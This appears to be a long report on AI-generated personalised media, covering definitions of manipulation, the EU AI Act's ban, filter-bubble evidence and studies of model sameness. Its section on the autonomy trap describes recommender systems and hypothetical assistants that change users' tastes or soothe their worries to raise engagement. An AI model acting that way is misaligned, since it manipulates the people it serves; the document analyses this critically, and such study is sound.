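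Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for doing so. Klenk first called this influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care. He also extends the account to systems that have a function but no intentions, such as YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos for their effect on viewers and not because they reveal reasons. This gives his account an advantage over both rival definitions, which require an intentional manipulator. A streaming service whose software learned to use cliffhangers by itself might not have one.

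Klenk's account has trouble with a case he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win. Klenk thinks she is still acting manipulatively. But the voters have received good reasons and can check them, so it's unclear what they could complain about. An app that plays soft noise to make its user sleepy is also indifferent to reasons, but the user downloaded it for that purpose.

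Klenk replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. In his 2021 paper, he argues that parents who use whatever works to get a toddler into a coat are manipulating the child, often permissibly. This lets him keep his definition, but it makes "manipulative" a much weaker accusation. He acknowledges that his account could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

### Four cases

Applying the definitions to four kinds of tailoring gives roughly these verdicts.

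| Case | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Sunstein: too little reflection | Klenk: indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thriller paced to Ann's taste | No | No | Arguably yes, but harmless |
| A news summary that silently omits what annoys her | Only if someone means to steer her decisions | Only if someone means to steer her decisions | Yes, if the aim is just to keep her reading |
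| A tutor that praises Maya to keep her going | Only if the praise is a hidden tactic | Probably not, if the praise is true | Yes, if the tutor chose praise only because it works |
| An advertisement timed to loneliness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ann knows a thriller is supposed to make her tense, and she wants it to. Sunstein notes that taking someone to lunch to cheer them up isn't manipulation unless it is also an attempt to influence their choices, and the same goes for frightening them with a film. But if the service places a cliffhanger at ten to midnight because its records show that Ann rarely switches off after one, the pacing influences her decision about when to go to bed. If she can't tell that the service timed it for her, all three definitions fit, provided someone at the company intended this.

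The news summary is harder to judge. If Ann asks for no sport, leaving it out is customisation, because it follows her instruction. But suppose the software stops including stories about care homes because she closes them. Her council then votes to shut the home where her aunt lives, and Ann doesn't object because she never heard about it. The omission was hidden, and it took advantage of a common weakness, the wish to avoid unpleasant facts. But the publisher only wanted to please her and had no interest in the vote, so the omission probably isn't manipulation under accounts that require an intention to steer her decisions.

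On Klenk's account, the system does manipulate Ann, though strictly it manipulates her reading and not her politics. That seems the more useful conclusion, since Ann's loss is the same whatever the publisher intended. A deliberate omission is easier to judge, as in one of Sunstein's test cases, where a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 of compulsory fees.

Whether the tutor manipulates Maya depends largely on what it tells her. "You found the common denominator this time" is true and gives her a reason to continue. "You're brilliant", sent because insecure pupils stay eight minutes longer when they read it, exploits a weakness without her being able to tell. On Klenk's account, even the true sentence is manipulative if the tutor chose it only for its effect. This is awkward because Maya reads the same words and gains the same reason to continue either way.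 But developers can check whether they trained the tutor to increase learning or minutes of use, which is easier than establishing why a human teacher was kind.

The advertisement resembles an example from Susser and colleagues, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people suspected of having depression, and only at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. They report that in 2017 an Australian newspaper published internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them, but didn't deny that it could. Sunstein argues that manipulation is more ethically objectionable when the manipulator is selfish and when it succeeds in bypassing deliberation. A company that sells a companionship subscription to lonely people at midnight could easily meet both conditions.

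If the advertisement said, "You seem lonely tonight, so we are showing you this," its influence would no longer be hidden in the simplest sense. Susser and colleagues argue that notice alone isn't enough, because people would also need to understand who is influencing them, how and why. Sunstein holds that an individual's consent can justify manipulation but that transparency can't. The Australian virtual-reality experiment gives some support to their caution, since telling people about the sensing made the chatbot seem less persuasive without clearly reducing its effect on their opinions.

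### Can someone be manipulated and still be autonomous?

Susser and colleagues describe autonomy as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions, which requires competence and authenticity. Competence means being able to think through a choice and act on it. Authenticity means that a person would endorse her values and goals as her own if she reflected on them. She doesn't have to reflect every time, since hardly anyone would be autonomous by that standard.

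They argue that manipulation damages both, because it can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, for reasons that aren't their own. This is true even if the manipulator is kind. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all his life and wakes up one day without it. He would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about where it had gone. The harm might still be worth accepting, for instance to save a life.

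In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein separates two objections to manipulation: that it insults people's dignity and agency, and that it threatens their welfare by replacing their own choices about their lives. The welfare objection is less secure, because it assumes that people know best what is good for them. Sunstein pointed out in 2015 that a smoker who desperately wants to quit might benefit a great deal from being manipulated. If the smoker had asked for it, the dignity objection would mostly disappear too.

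*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that online manipulation reduces autonomy has to show it by experiment. This is convincing for single episodes. A woman whom a salesman tricks into buying a car can still run her own life, and may even love the car. The argument is less convincing for what worries Susser and colleagues most, manipulation so routine that it becomes part of everyday life. But whether such manipulation reduces autonomy over time would also have to be tested, by following people for months to see whether they got worse at setting their own goals and sticking to them.

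### The autonomy trap

The phrase "autonomy trap" is associated with the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whose article *Mine Your Own Business!* called for public debate about the mining of personal data. Normally, a company uses a person's profile to choose what to show her, then updates the profile based on her reactions. In the trap, what she sees also changes what she likes, and the company then records her new choices as evidence of her tastes. She appears to be getting what she wants at every step, so neither she nor the company has an obvious reason to object.

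A system could change someone's tastes without anyone planning it. For example, a service might choose one of two kinds of programme to show a viewer each week for ten weeks. Kind A always produces 0.6 units of engagement. Kind B produces 0.4 at first, but she gets used to it, so it produces 0.1 more each time she sees it, up to 0.9.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
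| Only A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Only B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

A system that maximises engagement over the ten weeks will show her B every time, and no mixture of the two does better. The system gets 7.5 instead of 6.0 by changing her taste, although it has no goal of doing so.

The system's choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over four weeks A earns more than B, by 2.4 to 2.2. Over five weeks they are level at 3.0, and from six weeks onwards B is ahead. A system that plans only for the current week shows her A, because A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4. But if it shows her B at random three times, the next showing of B will earn 0.7, and from then on it will choose B. Occasional random choices can keep a profile from becoming too narrow, but here they also change the taste the system is meant to measure.

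Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version of this for a simple class of cases. They consider a system that scores each moment by a person's preferences at that moment. If permanently changing those preferences allows a higher average reward than leaving them alone, the system has an incentive to change them, provided it plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this kind of score.

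Limiting a system to short-term planning doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click today but later reduces the user's trust in the service, so only a system that plans further ahead will avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

The numbers in the ten-week example are invented, and real tastes may be harder to change. Most people in *PRISM-X* stood by their preferences from two years earlier, though those preferences were about how an AI should behave rather than what to watch.

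### Which tastes should count?

Suppose, for simplicity, that engagement measures how much the viewer likes a programme. By her tastes in the first week, ten showings of B are worth only 4.0, and the service should have given her A. By her tastes in the last week they are worth 9.0, and she is glad it didn't. The total value can be written as

V = R(x₁; θ) + R(x₂; θ) + … + R(x₁₀; θ)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the programmes the system shows and θ stands for the tastes used to judge them. When tastes never change, there is only one θ. When they do, somebody has to choose one, or use a different one for each week.

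Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing this and find a flaw in each. The middle column shows the result of applying each rule to the example, assuming that without the service the viewer would have watched A and kept her original tastes.

| Tastes that count | Choice | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has each week | B | Rewards the system for changing her |
| Those she ends up with | B | Ignores any objection she had before |
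| Those she began with | A | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Those she has each week, with any influence on them forbidden | A | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Those she has now, ignoring the future | A | Permits clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
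| All she could have, none of which may find the result worse than no system | A | Often permits only doing nothing |

Going only by someone's original wishes can turn out badly. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him and he becomes one, but then finds he hates it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep pushing him to write.

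In their example, Alice has the opposite problem. She tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that had learned to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly and felt fine about it. She would then approve of a change that would have horrified her at the start.

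More data about people's preferences wouldn't settle this. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story. Most people would side with the viewer's first tastes if B were a feed of conspiracy theories, but probably with her later ones if B were opera, even though every number in the table would be the same.

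One practical compromise would be to ask the user about the change in her tastes, both before and after it happens. Someone who enrols on an opera appreciation course wants to like opera more, and is usually pleased if it works. If the user wants the change in advance, and still endorses it after learning how the service brought it about, she has no complaint at either point. But requiring her to want the change in advance would rule out the films that people come to love only because a friend persuaded them to go. Ticking a consent box wouldn't be enough either, since few people could say in advance what it would be like to have different tastes.

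### The defence of tailoring

Defenders of personalisation can start with the example of a tailor, which Stanford CIS (2018) uses to introduce the subject. A customer lets the tailor take twenty or more measurements because she wants a suit that fits, and nobody thinks this takes away her freedom. People often like tailoring online, too. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, writes that many prefer targeted advertisements to random ones and appreciate a bookshop's recommendations, but also warns that personalised advertisements could exploit people's weaknesses. The technology think tank ITIF makes the positive case in the title of *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*.

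Tailoring content differs from tailoring a suit because choosing a person's films may change her taste in films. Teaching is a better comparison. Teachers adapt to their pupils and deliberately change what their pupils like, and a teacher who gets a bored class to enjoy Shakespeare has done well. Friends also adapt, choosing their moment, tone and examples.

Gârbacea adds that refusing to personalise isn't neutral either. A model trained on pooled ratings follows the majority, so if most raters prefer directness to careful caveats, it will be direct with everyone. The more preferences are involved, the fewer people this suits. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three independent questions, such as directness, formality and length, only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three. The other 78% get an answer that goes against at least one of their preferences.

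She supports this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to how companies train models, but any way of combining conflicting preferences still favours some people's values over others'.

Gârbacea goes further and calls aggregation a form of manipulation that works "through homogenization". That is too broad a use of the word, because a model that is equally blunt with everybody may serve some people badly but doesn't exploit anyone's particular weaknesses. Her more modest point still holds, so critics of tailoring can't treat the standard version as free of values. It doesn't follow that systems have to infer people's preferences, though, because a user who wants caveats could ask for them.

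She also accepts much of the critics' case. A personalised system could gradually shift what people want towards what suits the company, which she calls "preference laundering". Or it could satisfy their present tastes so completely that they never try anything else. She thinks safeguards can manage these risks, for example by letting style and emphasis vary while facts and safety stay the same for everyone. Ann's news summary shows how hard it would be to separate emphasis from fact, since every sentence in it could be true and leaving out the care homes could pass as a matter of emphasis.

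### Scale, hidden aims and exit

Critics can reply that a company differs from a friend or a teacher in its scale, its aims and how easily people can leave.

Scale doesn't turn acceptable influence into manipulation. A novelist may move ten million readers without wronging any of them, and a cruel guilt trip is manipulative even with a single victim. But scale lets a company experiment in a way that no friend could, by trying a thousand versions of a message on a million people and keeping those that work, without anyone knowing why they work. *Five Fears About Mass Personalisation* (Yeung, 2018) stresses that automation through global platforms makes such systems possible. Scale also multiplies the harm from mistakes. If a teacher misjudges what is good for her class, only thirty pupils suffer, and a colleague may notice.

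Hidden aims are a more serious difference, though they are also common in ordinary life. Friends recommend films because they want company, and teachers want good results for their school. Companies' aims are often fairly obvious. As Sunstein says, everyone knows that a car company wants to sell cars. Yeung describes a business model in which a company's value depends on how much attention it captures, and most users of a free video service could probably guess that it works in a similar way.

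People may know what a service aims to do but are much less likely to know how it pursues that aim with them in particular. Ann may realise that her streaming service is designed to keep her watching, but not that it lengthened tonight's chase scene because she seemed tired. A good test is whether she would mind being told. She probably wouldn't mind learning that the film was slow because she likes slow films, but she might well cancel if she learned that it ended on a cliffhanger because she has trouble switching off. By this test, many kinds of tailoring are harmless even when nobody explains them.

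Ann can delete an app in a minute, but a pupil can't walk out of school, and leaving a friend can be miserable. This difference seems to favour the companies, though some services do make leaving difficult. Klenk mentions the "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. Even without such tricks, an assistant gets harder to replace as it takes over more of someone's affairs. According to ITIF, Google introduced tools in 2026 that connect its Gemini assistant to a user's email, photographs, searches and YouTube. A rival would have to start without that information. This argument concerns convenience more than attachment, since memory did little for a model's appeal in the month-long British trial.

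A change in taste affects exit differently. In the ten-week example, the viewer could have left in the first week and lost nothing, because she preferred A and could have found it elsewhere. By the tenth week, going back to A would give her 0.3 units less enjoyment every week. She is still just as free to leave, but she no longer wants to. The same is true of someone whose teacher taught her to love opera, so the viewer's staying doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. But it also doesn't show that she would have agreed to the change, and a company can't use it as evidence that she did.

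## What happens to shared culture when people get different works?

People will have less in common if works made for one person replace the films, songs and news that many people share. There is little evidence yet on whether this will happen. The closest comparison is with recommender systems, where fears of a divided public have mostly proved exaggerated. Some researchers have the opposite worry, that generated works are growing alike, and both could happen at once.

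### What common works provide

Shared works give people something to talk about. If Ann and Ben both watched the same murder mystery last night, they can argue at work about whether the ending was fair. If each watched a mystery generated just for them, Ann has to explain hers before Ben can discuss it, and he can't point out a clue she missed.

Some works are also more enjoyable because other people enjoy them. *Solidarity in Consumption* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 2000) calls these "solidarity goods", and its examples include a popular film, a presidential debate and the Super Bowl. A morning coffee is a "solitary good", worth the same however many others are drinking one. An "exclusivity good", such as a holiday resort, loses value as more people enjoy it. People can enjoy a solidarity good even when they are apart. Someone watching a film at home, for example, may still like knowing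 that others are watching it. A film that only one person can see doesn't offer that pleasure, though that person might value it for its exclusivity.

Suppose five friends can each watch either a private film, worth 8 to the viewer, or a common film, worth 6 plus 1 for every other friend who watches it. If all five watch the common film, each gets 6 + 4 = 10, and nobody gains by switching to a private one. If all five watch private films, each gets 8, and nobody gains by switching alone, because the common film would then be worth only 6. The same friends, with the same tastes, could therefore settle into either habit, even though watching private films leaves them all worse off.

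Now suppose Ann's private film gets better and is worth 10.5 to her. She gains 0.5 by switching, but each of her four friends loses 1. But if everyone's private film is worth 10.5, all five are better off watching alone. These invented numbers illustrate how better private films can hurt or help a group, depending on how many of its members get them.

Shared works can also help people act together. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) discusses situations in which each person wants to join in only if others do. In his example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to invite them for a drink. Each cares mainly about the other's company. Even if both hear the friend, they may stay on the bus because neither knows that the other heard. They lack common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone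 knows it, and so on without end. People rarely think through all these layers, and tend to treat a public event as enough evidence that everybody knows.

A popular broadcast is a public event of this kind, because each viewer knows that many others are watching. Chwe thinks this helps explain why popular American shows could charge advertisers more per viewer. In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998), he argued that it also explains why companies tend to advertise "social" goods, which people want more when others want them too, on popular and expensive shows. If Ann sees an advertisement for a new messaging app that was made for her alone, she can't tell from it whether her friends have heard of the app. Some advertisers therefore have a reason to keep paying for programmes that many people watch.

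Eric Arias, then a graduate student at New York University, tested whether publicity matters when the content stays the same. Chwe describes the experiment in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015). With UNESCO's office in Mexico, Arias offered people in a village in Oaxaca an audio soap opera that discouraged violence against women. Some heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. Others, who lived beyond the loudspeaker's range, got it on a CD to play at home.

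The CD had no significant effect on attitudes, but people who heard the public versions became less accepting of violence and more pessimistic about whether it would decline. Since everyone was offered the same recording, the difference may well have come from knowing that the neighbours had heard it too. However, Arias surveyed only 340 people, and the village's hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, rather than random assignment.

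Sunstein (2007) adds in *Republic.com 2.0* that newspapers, magazines and television stations show people stories they would never have asked for. Someone with no interest in Nairobi may notice a story about it and change her thinking. Sunstein believes that democracy needs such unchosen encounters, partly because like-minded people push each other towards extremes. He and his colleagues had people in liberal Boulder, Colorado, and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. Afterwards, the people in Boulder moved to the left and those in Colorado Springs to the right, even in anonymous statements. Opinions within each city also became more uniform.

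This result doesn't apply directly to someone watching a private film alone, because she isn't in a group. Sunstein gives three reasons for the shift. Members hear more arguments for their own side, agreement makes them more confident, and they want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. A flattering assistant could provide the one-sided arguments and the agreement, but its user would have no group to keep up with.

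### How often would two people see the same work?

Suppose two people each watch ten works, chosen at random from a catalogue of N. The chance that they have at least one in common is

1 − C(N − 10, 10) ÷ C(N, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b works from a. The fraction is the chance that all ten of the second person's choices miss all ten of the first person's.

If people chose works at random, the chance of having one in common would be 92% with 50 works and only 2% with 5,000. With private works it is zero. Random choice from large catalogues would have almost ended shared culture even without AI. In practice, people's choices overlap more, because hits attract far more attention than other works and friends recommend things to each other. The table shows how much difference hits make.

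| How each person's ten works are made up | Chance of at least one in common |
|---|---|
| Ten at random from 50 | 92% |
| Ten at random from 5,000 | 2% |
| Five of the 20 biggest hits, five private works | 81% |
| Two of the 20 biggest hits, eight private works | 19% |
| Ten private works | 0% |

People who spend half of their viewing time on hits will usually have something to talk about, however many private works exist. Shared culture is at risk when private works replace the hits, because the chance that two people have seen the same work then falls quickly.

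Hits exist partly because people can see what others have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, showed this with a website, Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some people saw only the song and band names, while others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that they could watch the same market develop eight times.

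In every world, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among people who chose independently. The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Both the inequality and the variation between worlds were greater in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

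The visitors followed the crowd even though they couldn't discuss the songs with each other. They may have taken popularity as a sign of quality. A private film has no download count, so it can't attract a crowd in this way unless the viewer publishes it.

Music Lab also weakens one argument for shared works, because it suggests that luck helps decide which songs become hits. Someone who gives up the year's most popular song for one made only for her isn't necessarily giving up a better song, though she loses one that her friends know. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it.

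### Did the filter bubble happen?

Eli Pariser, the internet activist who coined the term "filter bubble", asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution there. One friend's first page of results had prominent links about the uprising, while another's had none. Pariser feared that such filtering would isolate people, make them easier targets for propaganda and weaken public debate.

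Small tests of search engines produced conflicting findings. The journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people with different politics run the same searches, and their results barely differed. In 2018 the search company DuckDuckGo had 87 Americans search Google for the same terms at the same moment, and most of them saw results that nobody else did. But DuckDuckGo competes with Google, which replied that results usually differ for reasons other than personalisation.

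Larger studies found that filtering had an effect, usually a modest one. Facebook's own researchers estimated that its ranking of posts led conservatives to see 5% less political content from the other side, and liberals 8% less. People's own choices made conservatives another 17% less likely to click on it, and liberals another 6%. Critics pointed out that the study covered an unusual 9% of users and that outsiders couldn't check the data. Another study, of 50,000 active news readers in the United States in 2013, found that search engines and social media contributed to political segregation, but that people did most of their reading on mainstream news sites they visited directly.

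Changing what people watch may also do little to change what they think. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, researchers built an imitation of YouTube and slanted its recommendations. Participants watched more of the slanted videos, but their opinions hardly changed. The experiments covered few topics and couldn't test the effect of years of such recommendations.

Reviews of this research have been fairly reassuring. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded in 2016 that there was little evidence for strong worries about filter bubbles. A 2022 review from the Reuters Institute found that search engines and social media generally led people to slightly more varied news. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that music recommendations gave listeners more in common. In a 2017 interview republished by Harvard Law School, Sunstein himself declined to say that people had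 become more isolated from diverse views, though he thought many of them liked to isolate themselves.

Encounters that people didn't choose can also backfire. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the opposing political side. The Republicans who did became more conservative, while the Democrats changed little if at all. Contact with opposing views is evidently not enough on its own to moderate people's views, though a newspaper article may be a gentler introduction to them than a stream of tweets.

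Most of this evidence is about systems that select existing works, and it may not apply to systems that generate new ones. If a recommender system slants Ann's news, her neighbour can still read the same articles, but a generative system could build the slant into a version that only Ann sees.

Chander (2002), in *Whose Republic?*, pointed out that web filters of the time relied on keywords and popularity, and couldn't recognise sarcasm, irony or a political viewpoint. A reader who asked for news about the Middle East would therefore still come across views she disliked. He thought this would probably remain true until the next revolution in artificial intelligence. Language models can now recognise a viewpoint and rewrite an article to remove it, so we can no longer rely on technical limits to expose readers to views they dislike.

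People also saw news from outside their filter bubbles because they used many sources. If Ann asks one assistant for all her news, she no longer visits the newspaper's front page, where she might have noticed Nairobi. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warned that problems could arise if personalised news became people's main source of information. Those problems would also be harder for researchers to detect, because they can estimate a newspaper's slant from the politics of the places where its readers live, but can't do this for a summary with one reader.

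Generation could also make people more likely to take an interest in material they didn't choose. A system could open the Nairobi story with a nurse on a night shift at a hospital there, and Ann, who also works nights, might read to the end. A service that measures only clicks and viewing time would have no reason to adapt the story this way unless doing so kept her reading longer.

### Different films with the same plot

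Works made for individual people can separate audiences and still resemble each other. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. On average, readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories written without AI ideas.

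Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for sameness across models. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then compared pairs of lists, a and b, with the formula

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

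which gives 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

Some of the overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues also described a smaller cluster of metaphors about weaving.

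Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures don't establish the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to the same requests, so it's unknown whether the models repeat themselves more than people do.

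Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time test with 15 newer models, and the river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. The rest compared time to many different things, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, with no second cluster. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this test exaggerates how alike the models' answers usually are.

They measured the variety with an "effective number" of comparisons,

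exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of comparison i. Three equally common comparisons would give 3. The result for all the answers was 6.23, but that included 132 answers that offered a menu of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number only 1.86. Someone who wants a single metaphor will therefore usually get the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably increased variety, so companies may not need to retrain their models to reduce the problem.

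*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides some of the missing comparison with people. It covers 23 models in 13 languages and includes human answers to the same prompts. The sameness generally appeared across the languages. Its strength depended much more on how well a model handled the language than on features of the language such as its word structure.

The river metaphor shows how works made for individuals can lack variety. If two people each receive an answer drawn at random from the 617 single metaphors, the chance that both get a river is 0.851 × 0.851, or about 72%. Their sentences will probably differ, so they may have received the same idea without having any work in common.

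The same could happen with films. Ann's heroine might be a nurse in Ann's home town, and Ben's hero a sailor in his. Both characters might find an old letter, forgive a brother and learn to slow down. Ann and Ben would have no shared scene to discuss, and neither would know that the other had seen the same plot. They would lose the benefits of a common work without gaining much variety.

These studies tested short texts, so they can't show how alike ninety-minute films would be. Personalisation might also make the films differ more, but only if a user's profile gives the model new ideas for the plot and doesn't just change the names, jobs and scenery.

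People can share a story even when they hear different versions of it. Generations of parents have told *Cinderella* in their own words, and their children could still talk about the glass slipper because the story had a name and they knew that others had heard it. A private film with a borrowed plot and a new title wouldn't give its viewer that knowledge.

### Whose shared culture was it?

Chander objects that the common works Sunstein valued mostly showed the lives of the majority. For minorities, he argues, the mass media offered a "Daily Them", in which people like themselves were rare or grossly distorted. People who never saw themselves in the common works may have little reason to miss them. Sunstein had cited Israel's former policy of having one television channel, which gave everyone the same issues to talk about, though he admitted the policy was troubling. Chander wonders whether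 Muslim and Christian Israelis would agree that the channel set a useful agenda for them.

Personalised works could give those viewers films about lives like their own, but they could also make the exclusion easier to ignore. If a studio can offer a minority audience private versions, it has less reason to change the film that everyone else sees, and majority viewers may never meet characters unlike themselves. Chander's hopes rested on online communities where members of minorities could find each other and speak for themselves, and a film made for one viewer doesn't create such a community.

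The sociologist Michael Schudson, replying to Sunstein in the Boston Review, argued that common experience also comes from everyday life, and that this source may be growing. Colleagues who watched different films last night, for example, still have the same manager and work in the same building.

People also share what they make. Showrunner lets users publish their episodes, and people on OpenAI's Sora app mostly watched clips by strangers. If Ann sends her film to twenty friends and they pass it on, a small group has that film in common, and it can gain popularity much as the songs did in Music Lab. Fans have long written stories about characters they love and read each other's. If people share generated works in the same way, generative systems would give them more works in common.

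Others may seek out common works because everybody else sees them. Chwe notes that the more popular a film is, the more a person might want to see it, and private films can't satisfy that wish. Audience surveys also suggest that readers want shorter news more than news tailored to them. But a wish for company may not be enough. If each of the five friends expects the others to stay at home with private films, all of them will do the same, even though they would prefer to watch something together.

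### What would show that culture was fragmenting?

If people spent more hours on private works, that wouldn't by itself show that they shared less culture. Ann might be watching her film instead of an old programme that none of her friends had seen either. Researchers would need to know what the private works replaced, and especially whether the biggest hits were getting a smaller share of total viewing time.

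The most direct way to measure shared culture would be to ask pairs of friends, colleagues and strangers every year what they had watched, heard and read in the past month, and count the pairs with something in common. Researchers could also ask people whether they thought others had seen the same things. Two neighbours may both have read about the closure of a local care home, but if each got the story in a private summary, neither may realise that the other knows. Without that common knowledge, they may find it harder to organise a protest.

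The average overlap in what people watch could hide a split between groups. If a country divided into two equal halves, each with its own 20 hits, and everyone watched five of their own half's hits, two people from the same half would have an 81% chance of sharing at least one. Two people from different halves would have almost no chance. The national average would be about 40%, but it could be the same in a country where everyone's viewing had become a little less alike. Researchers would therefore have to report overlap within and between regions, age groups and political parties.

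To find out whether private works cause the change, researchers could give some groups of friends a film generator for several months and compare them with groups that have only an ordinary streaming service. They should assign whole groups rather than individuals, because Ann's friends also lose something when she switches. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would be less reliable, since people who already watch alone may be the most eager to try private films.

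Researchers would need a separate test to find out how similar generated films are to each other. They could measure whether the plots repeat each other more than those of human-made films in the same genre, which would supply the human baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues ask for. Thrillers by human writers also repeat each other, so a high similarity score alone would mean little. The companies would have to keep the films and let researchers see them, which may conflict with viewers' privacy.

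The fear that shared culture will fragment would look mistaken if private viewing grew for years while the overlap in what people watch stayed level, both within groups and between them. Even then, the films could be growing more alike.

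## Which laws, company rules and designs can limit the harm?

Existing laws can stop the most damaging kinds of tailoring, but they leave services fairly free to make, for example, a film that keeps an adult up too late. The European Union goes further than most and bans seriously harmful manipulation and limits emotion-recognition software. Companies' own rules cover everyday behaviour such as flattery, but companies can rewrite them. Several designs look promising, though researchers have tested few on real users.

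### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. In its guidelines on the Act, which aren't binding, the European Commission breaks the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
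3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She then decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Her decision causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose Ann lives in the EU. The table shows how the conditions would apply to three ways her service might treat her. The answers are rough, because authorities have to judge each case on its facts.

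| Condition | A gentle comedy after a bad day | One cliffhanger timed for midnight | Months of such cliffhangers, until lack of sleep makes her ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on the EU market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative technique | Probably not | Arguably | Arguably |
| Impaired decision | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| Significant harm | No | No | Quite possibly |

Most tailoring would fall outside the ban because it doesn't cause significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a music service that infers listeners' emotions and plays songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. It considers significant harm unlikely in that case, and would presumably take the same view of a comedy. But it also notes that psychological harm can build up over time, and that addictive design can lead to anxiety, depression and insomnia.

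The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, such as when a system learned a manipulative technique in training. This makes it closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to the two accounts that require an intentional manipulator. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can consider one individual when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it could be in a film made for one viewer.

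A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness isn't such a situation, because anyone can be lonely, though the first ban may still apply. Neither ban would cover an advertisement timed to reach Ann when she is lonely unless it was likely to cause significant harm, and selling her an overpriced subscription probably wouldn't cause that much harm.

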